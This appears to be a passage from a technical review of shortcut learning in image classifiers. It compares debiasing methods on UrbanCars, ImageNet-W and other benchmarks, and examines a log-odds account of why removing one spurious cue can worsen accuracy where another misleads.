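CF+F closed the object gap but left the background gap almost unchanged, at -16.0 compared with -15.3 for ERM. Li and colleagues count this as amplifying the background shortcut, but a difference of 0.7 points is too small to support that. The shape of the edit may explain why only the object gap closed. The box around the car also contains some background, which the noise does not cover, whereas the second object normally lies outside the box.

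Even so, CF+F more than doubled accuracy on images where both cues mislead. In images that already had a misleading object, a misleading background lowered ERM's accuracy by 58 points and CF+F's by 20.

Across both tables, Li and colleagues mark nine of the twelve configurations (excluding ERM) as amplifying a shortcut. In five of these, the change is more than 6 points: CutMix, LfF, EIIL with either reference model, and JTT with the two-epoch model. In the other four (Cutout, AugMix, CF+F and JTT with the one-epoch model), it is about 2 points or less. The whac-a-mole effect is therefore real for several methods, but counting all nine overstates how widespread it is.

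Mixup, spectral decoupling and DebiAN did not widen any gap. Mixup's gains were small. Spectral decoupling left the background gap unchanged but cut the object gap by two thirds. It scored 61.2% on images where both cues mislead, higher than any of the methods that infer conflicting images. This is surprisingly good for a method that uses no information about the shortcuts, but the result comes from one dataset, and on Biased MNIST the same penalty scored slightly below ERM.

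### The same tests in 2026

Alavi ran several of these methods again on a rebuilt UrbanCars, along with three newer ones:

- SPARE groups the training images by the network's outputs early in training, so it too depends on the order in which cues are learned.
- Sebra also trains without group labels.
- ShortcutProbe works on a finished ERM model. It uses half of the validation images to look for directions in the network's features that stand for shortcuts, then refits the last layer so that it depends less on them.

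The figures are means over three runs, with standard deviations for worst-group accuracy. SPARE appears once with the optimiser settings shared by all methods and once with those from its own paper.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | -8.3 | -10.1 | -61.4 | 20.0% ± 1.3 |
| EIIL | 98.0% | -7.2 | -10.1 | -55.9 | 25.1% ± 2.3 |
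| SPARE, shared settings | 98.3% | -8.4 | -8.7 | -59.1 | 22.9% ± 1.4 |
| SPARE, original settings | 98.0% | -7.3 | -6.1 | -45.4 | 32.3% ± 2.6 |
| JTT | 92.2% | -1.2 | -16.4 | -16.5 | 71.2% ± 4.6 |
| Sebra | 91.9% | -3.8 | -14.8 | -23.2 | 60.3% ± 12.5 |
| ShortcutProbe | 94.3% | -3.1 | -3.3 | -2.9 | 88.5% ± 0.4 |

The ERM baseline's background gap is about half that of the 2023 baseline, and a misleading object now lowers accuracy slightly more than a misleading background does.

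Alavi also used a one-epoch reference model for JTT, and the background gap again narrowed while the object gap widened. Sebra shows the same pattern, but its object gap varied by 8.0 points between runs, even more than JTT's, so the widening could be due to chance.

EIIL's large whac-a-mole effect did not reappear in Alavi's rerun. Its object gap matched ERM's, and its other figures barely differed from ERM's. This may be partly because Alavi took every EIIL model from the last epoch, whereas Li and colleagues chose the epoch by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. Alavi did not run a hyperparameter search for any method, so low scores may partly reflect poor settings.

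SPARE shows that the timing assumption is fragile, because what a network learns early depends on how it is trained as well as on the data. Alavi rebuilt SPARE from its paper because no code was available, and found that with the shared settings the network's early outputs did not separate the minority groups. With the original settings, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.9% to 32.3%, still far below JTT's.

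ShortcutProbe is the clear exception because it narrowed all three gaps. It uses errors on held-out images rather than early errors on training images. The balanced validation set of UrbanCars provides many such errors, with the finished ERM model misclassifying an average of 143 urban and 76 country cars. Alavi also collected up to 200 of the hardest validation images in each class and found that about three quarters had a misleading background and about three quarters had a misleading object, so these errors provide evidence of both cues at once.

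Results on other datasets support this explanation. On CelebA, where ERM made several hundred validation errors per class, ShortcutProbe raised worst-group accuracy from 44.8% to 82.4%. On the one-to-one version of Spawrious, ERM made fewer than ten errors per class on the held-out images, and ShortcutProbe stayed at ERM's 55.1%. ShortcutProbe learns from errors, so it can do little when there are few useful ones, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

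Alavi also tested whether a network could learn to make the image edits. One network proposed edits, and CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, accepted those that seemed to preserve the class. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 24.0%, with a standard deviation of 7.9 points, which was no clear gain over ERM. The editing network tended to paint over what the classifier had to recognise, and CLIP still accepted 79 to 92% of those edits. When a perfect check replaced CLIP, the editing network found almost no usable edits.

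Results from methods that target both cues jointly show how much room for improvement remains. Li and colleagues swapped backgrounds and objects between classes for Last Layer Ensemble, which had gaps of only -2.1, -2.7 and -5.9. In the 2026 rerun, Alavi's PEEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% with exact edits to both cues.

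## Why removing one cue can lower accuracy where another cue misleads

On UrbanCars, methods that corrected for one cue often lost accuracy on images where only the other cue misleads, but gained accuracy where both do. This would happen if a classifier adds up the evidence from its cues, because the removed cue favors the correct class in the first case and a wrong class in the second.

Alavi develops this idea in the theoretical part of *Peel, Don't Whack*, a recent single-author preprint. Alavi relied on AI tools for parts of the theory, experiments and text. The central result rests on a standard calculation that a reader can check by hand, but the experiments need replication.

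### Adding up the cues

Suppose an image has one core feature and several spurious cues, each pointing to one of two equally common classes. Suppose also that they are independent of one another once the class is fixed, as the background and object are in UrbanCars. If a cue points to the right class in a share $r$ of the training images, seeing it multiplies the odds of the class it points to by $r/(1-r)$. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each cue adds or subtracts a weight of

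$$s = \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

Logistic regression, a linear classifier that predicts class probabilities, learns exactly these weights given unlimited data. It classifies an image correctly if the total for the right class is positive.

"Removing" a cue here means editing the training images so that the cue takes a random value regardless of class. This makes its strength $r$ 0.5 and its weight zero. The cue still appears in test images, but the classifier no longer uses it.

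For example, if a background and a second object both have strength 0.95, each has a weight of 2.94. If the core feature indicates the right class in 90% of images, its weight is 2.20. The table shows the totals for images in which the core feature indicates the right class.

| Cues that mislead | No cue removed | Object cue removed | Both cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 8.09 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
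| background only | 2.20 | -0.75 | 2.20 |
| object only | 2.20 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| both | -3.69 | -0.75 | 2.20 |

When only the background misleads, the object cue cancels it, and the core feature leads the classifier to the right answer. Removing the object cue leaves only the core feature to offset the background, so the total falls to -0.75. The classifier now gets these images wrong, although the background's weight is still 2.94. When both cues mislead, removing the object cue raises the total from -3.69 to -0.75, but the classifier is still wrong. Removing both cues makes it classify every group correctly.

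Removing cues lowers accuracy on data distributed like the training set, because the core feature is wrong in 10% of images and the cues often correct the prediction. In this example, accuracy on such data is 98.8% with both cues, 95% with only the background cue and 90% with neither.

### When a group gets worse

Let $F$ be the set of cues that mislead in a group, $U$ the set of cues that nobody has removed, and $s_c$ the weight of the core feature. The total for the group is

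$$M(F) = s_c + \sum_{j \in U,\, j \notin F} s_j - \sum_{j \in U,\, j \in F} s_j$$

Removing a cue $j$ that points to the right class in this group lowers the total by $s_j$. The answer changes from right to wrong exactly when

$$0 < M(F) \le s_j$$

In the example, $M(F)$ is 2.20 when only the background misleads and the object's weight is 2.94, so the condition holds.

In the worst group, every remaining cue always misleads, so the total is $s_c - \sum_{j \in U} s_j$. Removing any cue raises this total, so worst-group accuracy never falls, but it may not rise. In the example it stays at zero until both cues are gone, because a total of -0.75 still gives a wrong answer, just as -3.69 does.

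The formula for $s$ assumes that some training images contradict each cue and that the classifier learns calibrated probabilities, but neural networks often fit their training labels perfectly. Alavi therefore also analyses a linear classifier trained on data in which no example contradicts any cue. Training slowly moves this classifier's boundary toward the one farthest from the nearest training points. The same addition rule holds, but a feature's weight is now the square of its size in the input rather than a function of its correlation strength. With a core feature of size 1 and cues of size 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 1, 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49. Where the two smaller cues mislead, the total is 0.68, and removing the largest cue lowers it to -0.13.

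### How many cues have to go

According to the rule, the classifier is right on every group once the core feature outweighs all the remaining cues together. Removing the heaviest cues first achieves this with the fewest removals. In one of Alavi's simulations, the core feature has strength 0.80 (weight 1.39) and three cues have strengths of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.60 (weights 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41). Removing only the strongest cue makes the classifier wrong where only the second misleads. Removing the two strongest makes it right on every group, because the core feature's weight of 1.39 exceeds the remaining cue's 0.41.

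Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally Motivated Multi-Shortcut Identification and Removal*, had already argued that a developer need not address every possible shortcut. Their method takes a potentially long list of auxiliary labels for the training data, identifies the relevant shortcuts among them, and uses those to train a robust model. They report theoretical and experimental evidence that the method finds a sufficient set of shortcuts and that this makes better use of limited data. Alavi's condition concerns which groups a classifier gets right with unlimited data, so the two results give different reasons for not removing every shortcut.

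Neither result helps with a cue that nobody has thought of. Zheng and Makar's result requires an auxiliary label that corresponds to the shortcut, and Alavi's condition can show that the remaining cues are harmless only if someone knows their weights.

### Four cues on cats and dogs

The addition rule describes linear classifiers, so deep networks are a harder test of it than logistic regression. As expected, logistic regression follows the rule closely in simulations, where 98.4% of the 813 predicted drops in accuracy occurred.

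Alavi used the cat-and-dog task with its four cues (patch, tint, border and grating), each with strength 0.95. He or she trained five networks from scratch for each of the 16 possible sets of removed cues. Each network was tested on all 16 combinations of aligned and misleading cues, with every test animal appearing in every combination. There are 32 ways to remove one more cue, and comparing each on the 16 test combinations gives 512 cases.

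Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of the cases, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the removed cue had pointed to the right class and a remaining cue was misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

The agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any theory in which networks use cues predicts that removing a helpful cue lowers accuracy and removing a misleading one raises it. The 512 cases also share networks and test images, so they are not independent tests.

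Two other results bear more directly on whether the effects add up:

- **Combined effects.** For each trained network, Alavi measured how much reversing one cue changed the score for each image, then added these changes to predict accuracy when several cues mislead. The predictions were off by only 1.0 percentage point on average and explained 99.6% of the variance.
- **Size of the weights.** If a cue has a weight of 2.94, reversing it should change the score by twice that, or 5.89. When only one cue was left, the measured change was 6.00 for the patch, 5.82 for the border and 6.05 for the grating. For the tint it was only 3.14, even though its correlation strength was the same.

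The worst-group results also fit the rule. The animal alone allows about 73% accuracy, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.99, so a single remaining cue with weight 2.94 should outweigh it. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.0% with no cue removed, 0.1% with one, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. Removing every cue except the tint gave 22.1%, much higher than the other sets of three, which makes sense because the network used the tint less.

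Worst-group accuracy fell significantly in two of the 32 steps, by less than one point each time, from values already near zero. The worst group's average score margin rose in all 32 steps.

### The prediction that failed

Suppose the experimenter has removed every cue that misleads in a group, and then removes one that points to the right class. The rule predicts no change in accuracy, because the core feature is enough to give the right answer. In the experiment, accuracy in these groups fell by 8.5 points on average.

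Most of the loss came from removing the last cue. In those 32 cases accuracy fell by an average of 24.5 points, from nearly 100% to about 71%, compared with 1.8 points in the other 76. According to Alavi, some cats look like dogs to the network, and the helpful cues had been correcting these mistakes. The simple form of the rule covers only images in which the core feature indicates the correct class, so it doesn't predict this loss. A version that calculates a separate total for each image does, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.85 with the observed changes over all 512 cases.

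This explanation is plausible because accuracy on ordinary data also falls in the worked example, from 98.8% to 90%. But it also means the simple rule is unreliable for tasks where the object itself is hard to recognise.

### Eight cues, four of them removed

To test whether training a network to ignore several cues also makes it rely less on similar ones, Alavi added four more cues to the cat-and-dog pictures: a second corner patch, a small symbol, a coloured stripe and a fine checkerboard. The networks then trained on images in which the original four cues were random.

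In groups where only new cues misled, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. There are 15 such groups, one for each combination of one or more of the four new cues. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of them and rose in none.

A simple majority vote accounts for these figures. The four remaining cues had roughly equal effects on the score, and the network made almost no use of the animal. In four groups, one cue misleads and the other three outvote it. In six groups, two cues mislead and the vote is tied. In the other five, three or four cues mislead and the answer is wrong. Counting ties as half right gives an average accuracy of 7/15, or 46.7%, close to the observed 47.3%. The majority vote also explains why 11 groups got worse and four did not.

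Removing the new cues instead also lowered accuracy, from 98.0% to 48.6%, on images where only the original four cues misled. The network did not learn to ignore cues in general in either case, at least with drawn cues that each predict the label better than the animal does.

### A watermark on Waterbirds

The third test uses photographs and a core feature that networks recognise well. Alavi rebuilt Waterbirds and added a semi-transparent text watermark as a second cue, with a strength of 0.90 against 0.95 for the background. The results are averages over five runs of a pretrained ResNet-50.

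| Cue removed | Neither misleads | Only background misleads | Only watermark misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.6% | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| background | 99.3% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| watermark | 99.2% | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| both | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Removing the background cue lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark misleads. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background misleads. Worst-group accuracy, which is the average of each run's lowest group, rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background cue removed and to 85.8% with the watermark cue removed. Both drops in accuracy are much smaller than those on the cat-and-dog task, presumably because the model can classify most images from the bird alone.

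The size of these effects depends partly on the design. Alavi made the watermark bolder after finding that the network made little use of a fainter one, and also adjusted the cues in the cat-and-dog pictures so that networks would use them. The results show that the effect can happen with photographs, but they are weak evidence of how large it would be with naturally occurring cues.

Here too, the rule correctly predicts the direction of the changes but doesn't explain their size. Using average measured weights, the bird contributes about 4.7 and the two cues together about 3.5, so the classifier should be right even when both cues mislead, but it got a third of those images wrong. Alavi acknowledges this and attributes the changes to a minority of images in which the bird is harder to recognise.

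### Lost support or greater reliance

The main rival explanation is that a network that loses one cue learns to rely more on another. Like the addition rule, this predicts lower accuracy where the remaining cue misleads. But in the log-odds version of the rule, the remaining cue keeps the same weight, and only the support that the core feature receives against it changes.

Neither accuracy gaps nor flip rates can distinguish these explanations. In the worked example, reversing the background changes the answer only when the object misleads, but it always changes the answer once the object cue is gone. The flip rate on a balanced test set therefore doubles from 50% to 100%, although the background's weight stays at 2.94. An experimenter has to measure how much a cue changes the model's score to tell the explanations apart.

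The clearest evidence for lost support comes from a version of the watermark test in which Alavi trained only a final layer on top of a frozen CLIP image network. Removing the watermark cue lowered accuracy on images where only the background misleads from 94.5% to 84.2%, while the background's effect on the score hardly changed (5.5 before, 5.6 after). Removing the background cue lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark misleads from 96.2% to 89.5%, even though the watermark's effect on the score fell from 5.6 to 4.9. A frozen network cannot learn new features, so accuracy can fall without the network becoming better at detecting the remaining cue.

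Greater reliance on the remaining cue seems to contribute when the whole network is trained. After the background cue was removed, the watermark's effect on the score rose from 2.6 to 3.3 in the ResNet-50 and from 2.6 to 4.0 in a fully trained CLIP network. One of the cat-and-dog networks barely used the grating at first, but after the other three cues were removed, the grating's effect became far larger than that of harmless edits such as added noise. The log-odds rule cannot produce this switch to a new cue because its weights are fixed.

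Alavi warns that the scale of the scores varies between training runs, so modest changes in these figures could be misleading. The switch to the grating is too large to attribute to this variation. The most reasonable reading is that both mechanisms operate, and that lost support can widen a gap on its own.

### Where the addition rule stops applying

The rule treats cues as independent and their effects as separate. In CelebA, lipstick and makeup tend to occur together, so removing one would change how well the other predicts the label. Even in UrbanCars, where the cues are independent within each class, their effects may interact. Wang and Lu found that correcting the model's internal response to one cue increased the remaining effect of the other by more than 0.05 on their residual scale in 11.8% of cases. The increase was usually limited, and correcting the cues one after the other, at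 different layers if necessary, made it less common. If the cues' scores simply added together, there would be no increase, although part of it could come from how the scale converts scores into a distance.

The rule also assumes that the network already has the features, but a deep network may never learn the core feature if the cues are enough to fit the training labels, as apparently happened on the cat-and-dog task. The rule also does not describe how training proceeds, so it cannot explain why training the reference model for one more epoch reversed which UrbanCars cue JTT and EIIL made worse.

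Most of the methods tested on UrbanCars change which training images count most instead of editing the images, but for some of them the effect is nearly the same. Group subsampling with background labels, for example, reduces the background's strength to 0.5 and its weight to zero, as randomising the background would. The rule then correctly predicts the drop in accuracy where only the object misleads, and that a misleading background makes no further difference.

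JTT is harder to fit into the rule because it can overshoot. If its first model misclassified exactly the 5% of images with misleading backgrounds, repeating each of them 100 times would raise their share to 84%. The background's strength would drop to 0.16 and its weight to -1.66, so an urban background would count as evidence for a country car. In practice, the errors are also likely to include a disproportionate number of images in which both cues mislead. Repeating those would make the cues dependent on each other, whereas the weights assume they are independent.

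Editing only some of the images is another intermediate case. When Alavi edited half of them in the simulations, the removed cues kept some weight and only about 35% of the predicted losses occurred. In the worked example, editing half the images leaves the object with strength 0.725 and weight 0.97, which just keeps the total positive, at 0.22, where only the background misleads. In the watermark test, however, removing the background cue from half the images lowered accuracy by 3.8 points where only the watermark misleads, as much as removing it from all of them. Unlike the simulations, the watermark experiments also penalised networks for changing their predictions after an edit, which may have removed most of the weight that partial editing would otherwise leave.

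## How realistic the benchmarks are and whether their results carry over

Most of the results so far come from images that researchers coloured, pasted together, generated or selected to contain known correlations. Someone who needs a method for chest radiographs or product photographs doesn't have this control over the data. How well a result carries over therefore depends on how closely the benchmark resembles the data used in practice.

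| Benchmark | Training images | Spurious attributes | Correlation strength | Dependence between attributes within a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Color MNIST | drawn | two background colours | 0.99 and 0.95 | presumably none |
| UrbanCars | pasted photographs | background, second object | 0.95 each | none by design |
| Spawrious | generated | location | 0.87 to 1 | only one attribute |
| MultiCelebA | photographs | gender, age | 0.953 each | almost none |
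| MetaShift | photographs | surroundings | about 0.88 to 1 | usually only one attribute |
| ImageNet tests | photographs | watermark, texture, background | unknown | unknown |

The benchmarks with the most natural images give the experimenter the least control. UrbanCars is a compromise: its images look odd, but it uses backgrounds and accompanying objects as cues, and real photographs contain both. The colours in the MNIST variants have no obvious counterpart in a real task.

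The strengths of the spurious correlations in these benchmarks are mostly set by convention. Li and colleagues took their value of 0.95 from Waterbirds, not from a measurement of real data. That value isn't extreme, though. In some COVID-19 datasets, all the positive radiographs come from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any feature that separates the sources perfectly has a strength of 1.

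Real data also differ from all the controlled designs because nobody has a complete list of the cues. Benchmark scores cover only the attributes the designers thought of, and MultiCelebA showed how much accuracy can fall when the scoring adds two more. Li and colleagues limit their mitigation method to known types of shortcut, and cite a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without some prior assumption about them. One response is to search for cues first. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a method that looks for unexpected associations in vision-language models (models that take both images and text) and gives them readable names. Most earlier search methods examine the images on which a model does badly at a chosen classification task, but this method doesn't require one.

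### When cues mislead together

Cues with a common source tend to mislead in the same images, unlike the independent cues in UrbanCars. This difference matters for a developer who has labels for only one cue. Suppose that each UrbanCars class still has 4,000 training images and each cue still matches the class in 95% of them, but the number of images in which both cues mislead varies. The developer has only the background labels and balances the backgrounds within each class, as group subsampling does.

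| Images per class where both mislead | Images where only the background misleads | Object aligned where the background misleads | Object's strength after balancing the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 0.97 |
| 10 (UrbanCars) | 190 | 95% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.74 |
| 200 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

In the UrbanCars row, balancing the backgrounds leaves the object cue exactly as informative as before. If the two cues mislead together in 100 images, balancing the backgrounds lowers the object cue's strength to 0.74 without using any object labels. If they always mislead together, balancing also removes the object cue. The whac-a-mole effect should therefore be weaker than in UrbanCars when cues share a source, and slightly stronger when they tend to mislead in different images.

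GroupDRO's results on ordinary CelebA fit this prediction, since gender labels alone also helped with lipstick there. But CelebA differs from UrbanCars in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare several versions of UrbanCars that differ only in group sizes. Li and colleagues' released code should make these versions fairly easy to build.

### Why a watermark signals "carton"

The best-documented test on cues that nobody added on purpose uses ImageNet. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact person there. Li and colleagues found this cue with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. When a ResNet-50 classified cartons, the maps highlighted the watermark. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark, and the network classified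 only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of images across all 1,000 classes.

ImageNet-W measures the effect of a watermark by adding a translucent white one across the middle of every validation image. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. It reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% and raised the model's average predicted probability for "carton" by 7.6 percentage points from almost zero. On images of actual cartons, the watermark raised accuracy by 40 points.

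Two figures measure how the watermark affects each model. The watermark gap is accuracy with the watermark minus accuracy without it, over all classes. The carton gap is the same difference for cartons alone, so a positive value means the watermark helps the model recognise them. Zero is best for both. Over 19 models, the watermark gap averaged -10.7 points and the carton gap +26.7.

The wording of the watermark strongly affects how much accuracy drops. Li and colleagues tried seven texts on ResNet-50 and chose the one with the largest effect, partly because it looks most like the watermarks in the training data. The Chinese numbers from one to six lowered accuracy by only 6.1 points, and a Korean text lowered it by 12.3. The 26.7-point drop is therefore close to a worst case among the texts they tried.

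Part of the accuracy drop on watermarked images is probably unrelated to the carton shortcut. An Arabic watermark lowered overall accuracy by 7.8 points but raised accuracy on cartons by only 4 points. A CLIP model lost 4.4 points on ImageNet-W, while its average probability for "carton" rose by 0.01 points. The writing covers part of the picture, which could make any object harder to recognise. Without a control watermark that resembles no class, the watermark gap combines this effect with the shortcut.

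The carton gap, a more specific measure, was +12 for that CLIP model. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a very large web collection used to train some versions of CLIP. Models trained on data far beyond ImageNet may therefore plausibly pick up the cue too.

### Three cues in ImageNet

Li and colleagues combined ImageNet-W with existing tests for texture and background. The texture tests were Stylized ImageNet, which repaints each picture in a painting's style, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the objects. The background test was ImageNet-9, which pastes objects onto new scenes. The background gap is the change in accuracy when the new scene comes from a random class instead of the object's own.

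The table shows results for a ResNet-50 with only its last layer retrained. The three targeted augmentations each change one cue in the training images. One adds random watermarks, another repaints the texture, and the third replaces the background.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4% | -25.4 | +30 | -69.4 | -5.2 |
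| Watermark augmentation | 76.3% | -5.8 | +14 | -69.3 | -5.3 |
| Texture augmentation | 75.9% | -25.9 | +36 | -64.0 | -5.7 |
| Background augmentation | 76.0% | -25.0 | +36 | -68.4 | -4.7 |
| AugMix | 76.2% | -23.4 | +38 | -68.5 | -5.9 |
| JTT | 76.3% | -26.4 | +32 | -69.5 | -5.6 |
| EIIL | 71.6% | -33.5 | +24 | -66.0 | -6.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | -6.2 | +10 | -61.0 | -3.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that every existing method they tested in this way amplifies at least one shortcut. For example, texture and background augmentation both raised the carton gap from +30 to +36. They explain that texture augmentation preserves or sharpens the outlines of the watermark's characters, and that background augmentation doesn't change a watermark printed over the object.

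The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so each image accounts for 2 points and the rise from +30 to +36 is a net change of three images. The watermark gap, which uses all 50,000 validation images, was slightly narrower with background augmentation than with ERM, so the two measures of the same shortcut moved in opposite directions. Most of the other marked increases are a few per cent of ERM's gap, such as a background gap of -5.6 instead of -5.2, and the table doesn't include the spread between runs.

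EIIL's watermark gap widened by 8 points, more than the choice of test images could explain. But its ordinary accuracy also fell by almost 5 points. Its narrower gap on Stylized ImageNet is not an improvement, because adding the gap to the ordinary accuracy gives 5.5%, compared with 7.0% for ERM. EIIL seems to have made the classifier worse overall.

Watermark augmentation is the clearest success among the methods aimed at one cue, and it hardly changed the texture and background results. This would be expected if the watermark matters mainly for one class in a thousand. Removing it would then take away little support for the correct answer in other classes, so the other cues would cause few new errors.

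Li and colleagues found larger trade-offs when they compared networks trained end to end. JTT narrowed the watermark gap from -26.6 to -15.7 but widened the background gap from -5.5 to -6.8, with almost the same ordinary accuracy as ERM. Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large output scores, narrowed the watermark gap to -16.1 but nearly doubled the background gap to -10.9. Its ordinary accuracy was also 6 points below ERM's, so the penalty may have harmed more than the network's handling of backgrounds.

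Pretraining on more data had mixed effects in Li and colleagues' 2023 tests. SWAG, a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, had a background gap of -10.4 when they trained only a new final layer, compared with -5.4 for a supervised network of the same design. When they trained the whole SWAG network on ImageNet, the gap was -4.4. How a developer adapts a pretrained model can therefore matter as much as the pretraining. The large CLIP models they tested had narrower gaps than a supervised network for all three cues, except in one case where the Stylized ImageNet gap was nearly the same, but none of the gaps reached zero.

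### Whether benchmarks agree with one another

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that methods often rank differently on different benchmarks, so results on one often don't carry over to another. In published results, DFR had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in varied contexts. Across all methods, scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated.

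They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: an ERM model should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- Discriminative power: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark should agree most with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

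The last criterion needs a definition of "similar". Bell and colleagues train one model with ERM and another with a loss that gives small groups more weight, then compare how well each explains the labels of the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{wg}} \mid X_{\text{wg}}, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

Here $X_{\text{wg}}$ and $Y_{\text{wg}}$ are the images and labels of that group. A high $K$ means that the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. In a check on altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, $K$ rose as the correlation grew stronger. On Waterbirds, $K$ fell when noise hid the background.

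They then measured how quickly the agreement between two benchmarks falls as the difference between their values of $K$ grows. A steeper fall gives a higher score for convergent validity. The table shows some of their results, including a control dataset, Animals vs. Plants, in which the spurious attribute (the continent where the picture was taken) is too hard to see to be useful.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best method |
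|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | ReSample |
| ImageNetBG | -0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | -0.01 | GroupDRO |

ImageNetBG fails on all three criteria. It comes from the same collection as the ImageNet-9 background test but is scored differently. Bell and colleagues also reject Animals vs. Plants and the text dataset MultiNLI for lack of convergent validity. They accept MetaShift, but by these numbers it passes only narrowly, because it separates methods no better than the control dataset does. The paper sets no explicit cut-offs, so deciding which datasets pass is a matter of judgement.

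For a new dataset, they recommend calculating $K$, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value and using the method that did best there. They tested this on eight datasets, treating each in turn as the new one. On five, including one tie, the chosen method did at least as well as their two alternatives, GroupDRO (the best average over all benchmarks) and ReSample (the best average over the valid ones).

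The recipe's gains were small, and the largest difference was a loss on MetaShift. The closest valid benchmark to MetaShift was Colored MNIST, whose best method, LISA, reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.3% on MetaShift, compared with 80.0% for ReSample. Averaged over the eight datasets, the recipe scored 71.8%, ReSample 72.3% and GroupDRO 71.5%. The results support ignoring invalid benchmarks more than they support relying on the closest one. The recipe is also limited because the closest benchmark may not be close at all, as with MetaShift.

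The study covers little of the evidence on datasets with several shortcuts. It includes the indoor/outdoor version of MetaShift and a single-colour version of MNIST, but not UrbanCars, Spawrious, MultiCelebA or Multi-Color MNIST. $K$ is also a single number, so on datasets with several spurious attributes it could not distinguish one strong cue from two moderate ones. The recipe could then recommend a method that works for one cue but not the other.

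Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because outside annotators assigned each person a binary gender and the task could reinforce harmful views. The objection applies to MultiCelebA too, since it uses the same annotations.

### Pretrained models on UrbanCars

Most of the UrbanCars results come from a ResNet-50 trained on the dataset, but many developers now use a pretrained vision-language model without further training. The model compares an image with short descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a pickup car", and picks the best match. The 95% correlations in the UrbanCars training set don't affect such a model, so testing it on UrbanCars measures only associations it learned elsewhere.

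Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 openly available models of up to 3.6 billion parameters in this way. The best, a SigLIP model, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.4%, about the same as DFR's 86.9% in Alavi's rerun, although the SigLIP model did not have to unlearn a correlation in the training set. The benchmark was difficult for many other models. One with 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet, almost the same as the SigLIP model's 83.1%, scored 31.2%.

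Each group has 125 test images, so the best score has a sampling error of about 3 points. It is also slightly too high because it is the highest of 194 scores.

Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with ImageNet accuracy, 0.48 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA and only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The amount of training data had a correlation of 0.41 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. When two models differed only in size, the larger one did better on UrbanCars in 12 comparisons and worse in 13. Sarridis and colleagues conclude that scaling up models does not help against several biases at once.

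The choice of prompts affects this conclusion. With a different set of 80 prompt templates, the correlation between size and UrbanCars accuracy rose to 0.19. That is still weak, but the paper reports a correlation of the same magnitude elsewhere as statistically significant.

The individual scores also vary in ways that are hard to attribute to backgrounds and objects. In one series of CLIP models trained on the same data, worst-group accuracy was 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%, in order of increasing model size. This may be partly because some models lean towards one of the two classes whatever the picture shows, which lowers the worst group's accuracy. The descriptions may also contribute, since those for country cars are "truck", "jeep" and "pickup", but the class also contains minivans and city SUVs. Sarridis and colleagues publish only the worst-group figure for each model, but the full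 aligned/conflicting grid would help to separate these causes.

They suggest that larger models become better at exploiting context, because the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues were aligned but only 0.16 when both misled. The background results don't fit this explanation very well, since larger models also generally did better when only the background misled (a correlation of 0.49). The correlation dropped to 0.25 when only the object misled.

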